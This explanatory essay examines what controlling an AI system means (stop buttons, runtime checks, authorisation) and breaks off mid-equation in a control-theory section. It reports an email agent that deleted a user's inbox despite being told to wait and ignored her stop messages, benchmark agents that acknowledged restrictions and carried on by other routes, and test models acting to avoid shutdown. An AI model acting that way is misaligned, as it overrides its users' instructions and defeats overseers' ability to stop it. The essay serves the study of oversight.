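# What It Means to Control an AI System: Real-Time Command, Guaranteed Enforcement and Procedural Authorisation

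## What can it mean to say that an AI system is under control?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is, loosely, under control when people can determine what it does and does not do. Engineers, managers, lawyers and soldiers each brought their own meaning of "control" to the subject, so two people can agree that a system is "under control" while believing different things about it. Real-time command is a person's ability to direct, override or stop a running system in time to change what happens. Guaranteed enforcement is a mechanism that prevents specified actions or outcomes without waiting for a person to notice them. Procedural authorisation is a set of rules for who may permit an organisation to train, deploy, change or rerun a system, on what evidence and within what limits.

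Writers on AI risk have given more attention to losing control than to having it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but does not explain what control is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper notes that the term technically covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. It also reproduces a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which a system diverges so far from "authorised constraints" that its operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return the system to a safe state. This definition combines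 permission, prevention and live intervention. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is.

Much of the current concern is about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and can act through tools such as web access, code or payments. A run is one continuous execution of a system, whether to train it, test it or have it do a task. Deployment means putting a system to use on real work. The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. These are often different companies with different powers. A deployer can usually switch off its own copy of an agent but may have no way to retrain the underlying model.

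### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a garden furniture maker buys materials from three hundred suppliers. It rents an AI agent from a developer. The agent reads invoices, matches each one against the order and the delivery note, and sends transfers to the bank through the company's payment software.

A clerk who watches the list of outgoing transfers and can press a button to halt the agent has real-time command. Engineers would say that she is "on the loop" because the agent acts by itself while she watches; if every transfer had to wait for her approval, she would be "in the loop". The payment software provides guaranteed enforcement by rejecting any transfer above £10,000, whoever or whatever requests it, even when nobody has noticed anything wrong. Procedural authorisation means that nobody may switch the agent on until the finance director has signed a form setting the scope of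 the permission, meaning the tasks, data, tools, places and period that it covers.

Any one of these can exist without the others. Suppose an employee in purchasing installs the agent without asking anyone, and the payment software has no limit. The clerk still has her button. When she sees £80,000 about to go to a timber merchant she has never heard of, she presses the button and stops the payment. But only her attention prevented the loss, so the company would have no protection against a similar payment while she was away.

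If the company removes the clerk and restores the £10,000 limit on each transfer, the agent works through the night without anyone watching it or approving its payments. The limit blocks a forged invoice for £80,000, but a forger who splits the sum into ten invoices of £8,000 gets all of it. The guarantee holds in both cases because no transfer exceeds £10,000. The company wanted to stop fraud, but it only guaranteed a maximum size for each payment.

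Or suppose that the finance director has read the test results, questioned the developer and authorised payments to domestic suppliers until the end of June, but the software doesn't enforce those limits and there is no stop button. The agent keeps paying suppliers in July, and in August it pays one in Portugal. The company can show its auditors exactly which permission the agent exceeded, but the money has already gone. Scholars disagree on whether such a permission counts as control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) does not count governance as control, while the University of York treats the decision whether to deploy as part of human control.

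Real arrangements mix these kinds of control. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, gives the example of a policy that restricts access to protected data. The policy is separate from the identity check that blocks the agent when it requests the data, and a company can write the policy without ever building the check. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) mentions a program that will not execute until several people have entered their passwords. If the finance director's signature worked like that, the agent could not start without it, and the procedural rule would be enforced.

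Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, while institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to use those means. A clerk may have a button that halts an AI agent, but if her manager has told her never to hold up a payment, she lacks stop authority, the recognised right to use the button.

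Parts of this division predate current AI agents. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied American policy on self-driving vehicles and on autonomous weapons, where the usual phrase is "meaningful human control". They distinguished direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on how far one can trust the machine's performance. Manheim and Homewood draw a similar distinction, arguing that control needs either limits defined beforehand or a human judgement made on the spot. A fuel injector pump runs on defined limits alone, because it works too fast for anyone to supervise. But they argue that limits suffice without a human only if the designers have formalised every relevant system and every scenario in which the limits need to apply. The company can easily formalise a ban on transfers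 above £10,000, but it keeps a clerk because "pay only genuine invoices" is harder to formalise.

### What a claim of control leaves open

If the furniture company tells its bank that its payment agent is under control, the bank learns very little. It does not know, for example, who has that control. The clerk can halt the agent, the software team can change the limit, the director can refuse to sign and the developer can withdraw the model. Critch and Krueger note that where several people oversee one system, a shutdown might require all of them to agree, or any one of them might have the right to order it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, warns that when it is unclear who holds authority, each party may expect the other to act.

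The bank also doesn't know what the company controls. It could be a single transfer, a run, the model behind the run, or the whole organisation's use of agents. Halting today's run does not change the model, and somebody can start another run tomorrow. Even a single transfer raises several separate questions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what a system is capable of, what is feasible at the moment, what authority the actor holds, and whether this particular action is authorised. Under its formal rule, a request *q* can go forward at time *t* only if Authorize(*q*, *t*) = Permit and the request is feasible in the current state of accounts, platforms and resources. A request that passes both tests still faces a final check at the point where the action would take effect. The furniture company's agent is capable of paying anyone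 with an account number, but it can do so only while the bank is online and the account has money in it. It has authority to pay domestic suppliers. A transfer to a domestic supplier for timber that never arrived can satisfy all of these conditions and still be a payment that the company would have refused.

Whether an AI system is under control also depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end, which one can describe as a machine plus an outside check or as a single system that includes a human. Similarly, the agent and the payment software, taken as one system, cannot send £80,000 in one transfer. But that ceiling is in the software and doesn't limit the agent itself, so it is irrelevant if somebody gives the agent a company credit card.

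Timing also matters. For Rosenbacke and colleagues, a capacity to act counts as control only if it can be used while intervention can still change the outcome. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the point after which nobody can undo the harm. Suppose the bank collects the day's transfers at five o'clock and cannot recall them afterwards. A clerk who spots a forged invoice at ten to five has ten minutes to stop the transfer. If she only spots it on the monthly statement, the money has already gone, and Manheim and Homewood would call her work oversight because she is reviewing what the system has already done.

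The bank might also ask which failure the company has in mind. The halt button helps when an agent goes wrong visibly, and the limit helps against a large theft, but neither does much about a forged bill for £900 or an agent that quietly stops paying someone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a different standard, under which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that standard, an agent that has never lost any money may already be out of control if nobody can predict what it would do with an invoice in an unfamiliar format.

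Stopping an AI system can also do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the dependence of important functions on a system among the things that affect whether people can intervene, and looks for arrangements that let people interrupt some components while essential functions continue. If the three people who used to pay the suppliers have left the company, pressing the button will stop the timber deliveries within a few weeks, so the clerk will hesitate to press it even though it works perfectly.

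These controls differ in reliability. The software presumably rejects every transfer over the limit unless it has a bug, whereas on most days the clerk catches most of the problems in what she checks.

### Control as setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Nobody controls winning an honest lottery either, because nobody can do it reliably. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a "system". The definition is deliberately broad enough that a political party or a school teacher can be in control without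 the physical levers that engineering definitions assume.

One of the definition's four conditions is that the entity can set goals and keep resetting them. The furniture company has told its agent to pay valid invoices within thirty days, but when cash runs short, it wants to change this to sixty. If only the developer can change that setting, and the developer has gone out of business, the agent will keep paying within thirty days and the company will have lost some control of its own cash.

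The system must also contain a working control loop that repeats sensing, decision-making and intervention for as long as the goal stands. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. In the company, somebody reads the bank record, judges whether the payments match the orders, and cancels a transfer or rewrites the agent's instructions. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a bank record that arrives only once a month comes too late. Chin and colleagues add, drawing on the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, that whoever decides must have a good model of what they are acting on. A clerk who does not know that timber prices doubled in the spring will halt the wrong payments.

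A loop is of little use unless it has enough capacity to meet disturbances. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety", a term they take from Ashby. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. The clerk lacks it if she can check sixty transfers a day and the agent sends two hundred. Only the capacity that a system will actually use counts, and this can be much less than the capacity it has. For example, a halt button adds nothing in the last week of the quarter if nobody is allowed to press it that week.

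The remaining condition is that the goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. An agent told to empty the invoice queue may pay the same bill twice, since paying both copies clears them from the queue. Chin and colleagues observe that alignment and capacity often conflict, because rules that keep a part aligned also limit what it can do. The £10,000 limit blocks a large fraud, but it also blocks an honest £14,000 bill for a new saw.

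They express the result as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it and returns yes or no. An entity is in control generally if it only chooses pairs for which the function returns yes. It is in control of a particular goal if it has a system available for which the function returns yes. A yes means a good chance of success, not certainty, because loops fail and no system can meet every disturbance. The furniture company can therefore be in control of paying on time but not of never paying twice.

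Control has levels. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive without deciding how each driver steers. Control also always belongs to someone, so a company may have it while its clerk does not. People can even lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, and forged invoices could similarly overwhelm the furniture company even if its own agent did nothing wrong.

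Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who reject the idea of controlling social systems and hold that outsiders can only "perturb" them and not command them. Chin and colleagues reply that what they call control is very close to the methods these critics recommend instead, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions.

Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as plausible and as reliable. This matches how people talk, but it creates a more practical difficulty, because the company can gain control by lowering its aim. If it changes the goal from "no fraud" to "fraud below one per cent of payments", the same agent with the same clerk may go from uncontrolled to controlled.

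The definition also doesn't distinguish between the clerk, the limit and the signature. The clerk is part of the control loop, the limit constrains a subsystem, and the signature is one way of setting a sub-goal, but all three belong to the system by which the company gets its suppliers paid. If the payments come out right, *f* returns yes, whichever of the three was responsible. Yet each fails under different conditions, the clerk when she is at the dentist, the signature in July, and the limit when a forger splits an invoice.

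## What must be in place for a person to command or stop a system while it runs?

Before anyone presses a stop button, a sign of the problem must appear where a person can see it, and that person must notice it, understand it and decide to act. The command then has to reach the system and take effect. A person has real-time command only if all of this fits inside the intervention window:

*t*(appear) + *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(reach) + *t*(take effect) < *W*

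Each *t* is the time that one step takes, and *W* is the length of the window.

Suppose a mail-order company has an agent that deletes duplicate records from its customer database at 20 a minute, and the agent starts deleting the records of different customers who share a surname. The deletions appear in a log immediately. The employee on duty takes 90 seconds to notice them and see what is wrong, and another 30 to decide to halt the agent. The halt command takes 10 seconds to reach the agent and stop it. In those 130 seconds the agent deletes about 43 more records (20 × 130/60).

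Whether she was in time depends on *W*. If the company keeps a backup until midnight, she has hours to spare. If there is no backup, the first wrong deletion is permanent, and the halt can only limit how many follow. If the staff could rebuild up to 30 records by hand from old order forms, the window is 90 seconds, which run out just as she starts thinking about what to do.

An instant halt would save only three of the 43 records, whereas a display that let her notice the problem in half the time would save 15. Slowing the agent to five deletions a minute would cut the number of records deleted from 43 to 11, even if she reacted no faster. The company can choose that speed and how much the agent does between checks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

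For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying a required response, a deadline and a responsible authority for every monitored condition. According to the paper, people are too slow to respond to many collisions and falls, so automatic protection should handle these. It recommends involving people when there is time to think, for example to resolve an ambiguous situation or choose how to recover from a fault. When a robot hands control to a person, it should show what it was doing, what the hazard is, which actions are available and how much time remains.

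### What the person needs to know

John McDermid, writing in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), says that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. He adds that the knowledge should come from outside the system. For example, a judge who receives a recommended prison sentence from a computer can consult case law, but someone who knows only what the system displays may end up clicking "OK" automatically.

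*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this point. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so checking it requires a search of the literature. Likewise, the database agent's own log may show "duplicate removed" beside every deletion, right or wrong, so an employee needs to check the order forms or telephone the customer to find out which deletions were correct.

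People also lose skills they rarely use. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) raised this worry early. As Li, Liu and colleagues summarise it, automation gives operators fewer opportunities to practise while leaving them the hardest exceptions. The mail-order employee used to merge duplicate records herself and knew which families had three customers at one address. After two years of watching the agent do it, she may no longer know, yet the cases that reach her are the ones the agent could not resolve. McDermid also mentions evidence that people may be unable to sustain concentration and unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust.

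### Approving, steering, overriding and stopping

The employee approves the agent's actions when it waits for her consent before deleting a record. She steers it when she tells it during the run to leave customers with different first names alone, and it continues under the new instruction. She overrides it when she replaces one of its decisions with her own, for example by keeping a record it had marked for deletion. She stops it when she ends or suspends the run. If the agent no longer follows instructions, she cannot steer it, but she can still stop it as long as she can reach the process or the machine.

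When an operator is slow to respond, the effect depends on whether she is in the loop or on it. If she has to approve each deletion, the work stops while she is away, but if she is only watching, the deletions continue.

Approval therefore looks safer, but it needs a lot of staff. Suppose an insurer's agents send 600 requests an hour and a reviewer needs 40 seconds to judge each one. That is 24,000 seconds of reviewing every hour, or 6.7 people's work, so the insurer needs seven reviewers on duty. If one goes to lunch, the other six can handle only 540 requests an hour, and the queue grows by 60 an hour. To keep seven on duty day and night, the insurer would need about 34 employees on 35-hour weeks. Two reviewers on duty would be enough if they spent 10 seconds on each request, but they would have time to read little more than the first line.

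The insurer could instead check the work at intervals. Li, Liu and colleagues suppose that each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the steps before it were correct. A stretch of *L* steps is then free of errors with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the company wants that probability to be at least *τ*, the longest stretch it can allow between checks is

*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋

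where the brackets mean rounding down. If each step is 95 per cent reliable and the company accepts an even chance of an error-free stretch, it can check every 13 steps. If it wants a 90 per cent chance, it has to check every two steps, which is not much better than approving everything. The formula also assumes that somebody has measured *p* for the work in question. The paper adds that checks belong before any action that nobody can undo, however short the stretch.

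### Do reviewers notice?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer is attentive for the full 40 seconds. Some of the best data on whether this holds comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

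Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But many users also turn off some or all of the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

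Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

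Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding a person behind the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A reviewer who saw only the few doubtful requests might do better than one who had just clicked through fifty routine ones, but the experiment did not test this.

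These numbers call for caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and because the testers were working on somebody else's code with nothing of their own at stake. An engineer changing her own company's payment system presumably reads more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its data from real use nevertheless point in the same direction as the test results. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, a model did the grading, and users were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

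Reviewers seem to do better with larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some users probably reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. But it suggests that they are reading the plans. One plan can also replace dozens of separate requests.

### From approving to watching

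Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common over a similar range of experience, rising from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next.

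Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching the agent so that they can step in (being on the loop). This is plausible, but part of the increase may arise simply because users who must approve every command can redirect the agent at the next request and have little need to interrupt. The data also cannot show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

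Users seem to have interrupted the agent mainly to steer it rather than to deal with emergencies. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently deleting the wrong records will not pause.

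People are going longer between checks on the longest tasks. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If someone starts a task that long and goes to a meeting, *t*(notice) may be most of an hour.

That is tolerable if the window is long, as it seems to be for most actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). If the same proportion of the insurer's 600 requests an hour were irreversible, about five an hour would need prior approval, and a single reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each. But the insurer would need a reliable way to identify those five. Anthropic's estimate came from Claude's classification of individual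 actions, and it covers many kinds of work, half of it software engineering. An agent that mainly sends letters to policyholders would have a very different proportion.

### A command also has to be interpreted

Cutting the power to a machine requires no understanding on the machine's part, but an order in words does. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" and distinguishes four types of control by how the car responds. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, give short definitions of them, which one can apply to the car as follows:

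| Type of control | What the system does with an order | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Takes the words literally | Brakes at once in the fast lane |
| Implicit | Applies common sense to the words | Pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops |
| Aligned | Also infers what the person intended | Concludes that the passenger feels sick and stops at the next lay-by |
| Delegated | Decides for itself what is best for the person in the long term | Drives on to a hospital, or stops when nobody has asked |

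Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is an undesirable form of control. Human language is ambiguous, orders can conflict, and a system can satisfy the words of an order in a way nobody wanted. Some orders are malicious, and some are impossible to obey, such as "Disobey me". Full delegation avoids these problems but gives up control, because the system acts on its own judgement of what is good for people rather than on their orders. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* explains that the two types of control in between involve a trade-off. A system with more freedom to interpret its orders is less likely to do harm by following a bad one, but is harder to predict and therefore harder to control.

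Yampolskiy was mainly concerned with a worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. With an ordinary agent, a company can choose a different type of control for each kind of command. The agent can use its judgement to follow an instruction like "be careful with the older records" and still obey the stop button literally. The trade-off remains for every order given in words, including "stop" if the agent has to interpret it.

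Even halting a system outright can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot that is balancing or supporting a person may first need to put its load down or retreat. McDermid calls the safe condition such a system must reach its "minimum risk state". A car may need a few tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, while a ship may need several days to reach port. These delays are part of *t*(take effect), and a faster stop button would not shorten them.

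### The email deletion of February 2026

A widely reported case shows that a command can fail even when the person giving it has done everything right. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, on her Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started to empty the inbox anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

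Yue noticed what was happening, understood it and decided to stop the agent. She told it to stop twice, in different words, but the messages had no effect. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots of them that she posted. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer and kill the processes there. In terms of the inequality, the last two steps failed. From her phone she could only send messages to the agent, which was busy deleting. Killing the processes did not depend on the agent interpreting a message, but she could do that only at the computer.

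Her instruction to wait had not put her in the loop either, because the software still let the agent delete emails without her consent. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tested the agent on a small "toy" list of emails and then released it on her whole inbox, which was too large for the safeguards that had worked in the test. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". In compaction, the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more, and an instruction can be lost. These accounts, including the technical explanation, rest on Yue's own posts and not on an independent investigation.

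### Control signals that outrank the task

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, propose "controllable AI systems", in which a command to stop or change course would not depend on how the agent interprets a conversation. They argue that alignment, or training a model to behave as people intend, shapes what a system usually does but doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it when it does something else. In their design, every tool request, such as deleting a file or sending a message, goes through a separate control layer that tracks what the agent is doing and can block, redirect, pause or end the run.

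They list five properties that such a system needs. Control signals must take priority over the task (authority). A stop must work in time and end any attempt to continue by another route (interruptibility). The limits must bind while the system is in use, not just influence its training (runtime enforceability), and they must survive long conversations and attempts to overwrite them (persistence). The system must also keep records that let people inspect what happened (auditability). If Yue's agent had worked this way, her first "stop" would have put the control layer into a stopped state, and the layer would have refused every further deletion regardless of what the agent had read or forgotten. Models in some tests have acted to avoid being stopped, which is another reason to keep the stop outside the model, although *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose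 AI* rates the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible".

Li, Feng and Sun built a benchmark called ControlBench to show that current safeguards fall short. It contains 900 risky tasks in six categories, such as gaining unauthorised access to a system or tampering with software that others rely on. Each task includes a restriction, and the agent fails if it continues towards the prohibited goal. OpenClaw, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed in 63 per cent of cases. Two sets of added safeguards reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the agent failed at least 90 per cent of the time with or without the added safeguards. It often acknowledged the restriction, added a warning and then carried on by a slightly different route.

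These numbers are weaker evidence about stopping an agent than they may seem. The researchers wrote the restriction into the task description and derived many of the tasks from techniques for tricking models into harmful behaviour. The benchmark mostly measures whether an agent will refuse a harmful task or respect a written limit, not whether a person watching it could halt it halfway through. An agent also failed if it gave useful advice towards the prohibited goal, even if it took no action. GPT-5.2 is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models. The result does support the narrower claim that a restriction in words does not reliably limit an agent, and such a restriction also failed in Yue's inbox.

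Li, Feng and Sun present their framework as a design target and did not build it, so nobody knows yet whether a control layer could follow a long task well enough to recognise when an agent is pursuing a prohibited goal through harmless-looking steps. They acknowledge that such a layer could block too much and interrupt people unnecessarily. Anthropic's figures suggest that people would then turn it off, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions already started with the permission checks off. Li, Feng and Sun also raise, but do not settle, the question of who should have the authority to interrupt or override a system. If a signal outranks every task, anyone who can send it, including someone with a stolen password, can halt or redirect whatever the system is doing.

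## Can any mechanism guarantee what a system will and will not do?

A mechanism that automatically enforces a limit avoids the delay while a person notices a problem, understands it and decides what to do. How much the mechanism can guarantee depends on what it is required to do. Suppose a wholesaler keeps vaccines in a cold room that must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and an AI agent adjusts the cooling to save electricity.

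The easiest promise for the wholesaler to keep is that the agent will never set the thermostat above 8°C. This is an action-level guarantee. A few lines of code in the thermostat can reject any higher setting without information about the vaccines, the weather or the agent.

It is harder to guarantee an outcome, such as the vaccines never getting warmer than 8°C, because the thermostat setting is not the only thing that can warm them. The power can fail, or a driver can prop the door open while unloading. The wholesaler would have to identify and block every way the vaccines could get too warm.

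It is harder still to promise that every clinic will have usable vaccine on the day it needs it. A wholesaler could prevent spoilage by keeping its cold room empty, but then it would have no vaccine to supply. It needs somebody to order the right doses, a manufacturer to deliver them and a van that starts in the morning, and blocking actions can't make any of these happen.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, propose a central layer that enforces machine-readable policies on every AI component while it runs. Such a layer can block actions, but they also claim that it will pre-empt the "market failures" that worry regulators. Market failures are outcomes in the wider economy, and a group of systems could contribute to one even if each system obeyed its policy.

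### Checking an action before it happens

A check before execution sits between the agent and the software that carries out its requests. It compares each request, such as "set the cold room to 9°C", with a rule, then allows or refuses it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, adds that a check can delay the request, refer it to a person or change it, for example by substituting 8°C.

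Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows how to write such a rule as an automaton, a set of states with a list of the steps a program may take in each. One of its examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, in which the program may send any number of messages. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a "file read" state, in which sending is not permitted. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates the program before the message goes out.

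A monitor can reliably enforce a rule only if it receives every relevant step the program takes. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. The monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must have no way to alter the monitor. An agent that can edit its own permissions file fails this last condition, however well the rule is written.

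### Why halting cannot make good things happen

Schneider also proved a limit on what such monitors can do. A monitor that only watches a program and halts it has no information about what the program will do next. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step. If Γ is the set of acceptable executions and σ is an execution, this means

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

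where σ[..*i*] is the execution up to step *i*. In words, if an execution breaks the rule, there is a point after which nothing the program does could put it right. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, or informally "nothing bad happens". "Something good eventually happens" is not a safety property.

In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service, and the rule is that the seller must eventually provide it. If the seller has not provided it today, it may still do so tomorrow, so the monitor can never conclude that the seller has broken the rule. Halting the seller's program would only ensure that the customer got nothing. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after taking the money the program may do nothing except serve the customer, but the program can obey that rule by doing nothing.

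Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because a seller who has three days to deliver is definitely late on the fourth. A monitor still can't enforce it by halting the program, since that does not stop the clock. The cold room has the same problem. "Never above 8°C" has a definite moment of violation, but halting the agent does not stop the room from warming and may stop the cooling. A mechanism that can also take actions of its own, such as starting a second compressor, can do more if that compressor works.

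Other rules fail because they concern more than one execution. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor that observes only one execution cannot check that. The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything.

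John McDermid of the University of York uses the term "automated off switch" for a mechanism that shuts a system down when it leaves its permitted range. One such switch suspends trading in a share whose price has moved too far. He recommends these switches where shutting the system down does no harm. Before anyone starts the system, engineers need evidence that the switch will detect a violation in every scenario of use, act in time and shut the system down safely. This is harder to show for a system that keeps learning while in use. Switching off a vaccine cold room would ruin the vaccines, so its cut-off should hand the cooling over to an ordinary thermostat set to 5°C.

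### Which rules belong in a check?

Organisations take many of their rules from management standards, which set goals such as accountability without specifying any code. Koch proposes a rubric for deciding which of these rules software should enforce at run time. A rule is a strong candidate only if the event it governs can be observed before it happens, the rule is precise enough to apply without much judgement, the organisation can tolerate the intervention, and a review afterwards would come too late.

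He applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies for a company. The last column of the table below gives his ratings for four of the company's rules, and the answers in the other columns show how the criteria might lead to those ratings.

| Rule | Observable beforehand? | Determinate? | Tolerable? | Later review too late? | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | Yes, the order names the vendor | Yes, there is a list | Yes, staff can add a vendor | Usually, once the order has gone out | High |
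| A person must approve purchases above €5,000 | Yes, the order states the price | Yes | Yes, if large orders are rare | Usually | High |
| Staff must be able to trace and replay every action that changes something | Yes | Mostly | Yes, recording rarely delays work | For making the record, but not for reading it | Medium to high |
| Supplier rankings must be fair, explainable and open to challenge | Rarely, since bias may only show over many rankings | No | Doubtful, since the check would often be wrong | No, a supplier can appeal | Low |

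For the rule about fair rankings, Koch recommends careful design, regular audits and human review of exceptions. A company could turn this rule into a check, such as "no supplier may receive more than 30 per cent of orders", but that would be a different rule. Koch recommends asking whether a control preserves the meaning of the original aim or narrows it into something misleading. To make this easier to inspect, he writes each control as a list of the actor, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person accountable.

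Even a high rating is only a judgement about actions. The list of approved vendors blocks orders to other vendors, but it doesn't block an order for 4,000 unnecessary chairs from an approved one. Koch also points out that checks work best when the designers have already given the agent few tools and limited credentials. For example, an agent that can't access the payroll system doesn't need a rule about payroll.

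Many newer checks use an AI model to judge whether a request looks dangerous. They can handle rules that are hard to write down, but they make mistakes. Anthropic's automated check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in its test, and ToolSafe, a system Koch cites, reduced harmful tool requests under attack by 65 per cent on average. These filters are useful, but they do not guarantee that a particular action will never happen. Koch presents his own rubric as a set of heuristics and leaves testing it on real agents to future work.

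### Control theory

Engineers who work with physical machinery have a stricter idea of control. In control theory, a system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if one can work out its state from its inputs and outputs.

Suppose the wholesaler has two identical cold rooms that share a compressor, which always cools both equally. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their temperatures, *x*₀ is the temperature outside, *k* measures how fast heat leaks in and *u* is the cooling, then

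d*x*₁/d*t* = −*k*(*x*₁ − *x*₀) − *u*
d*x*₂/d*t* = −*k*(*x*₂ − *x*₀) − *u*

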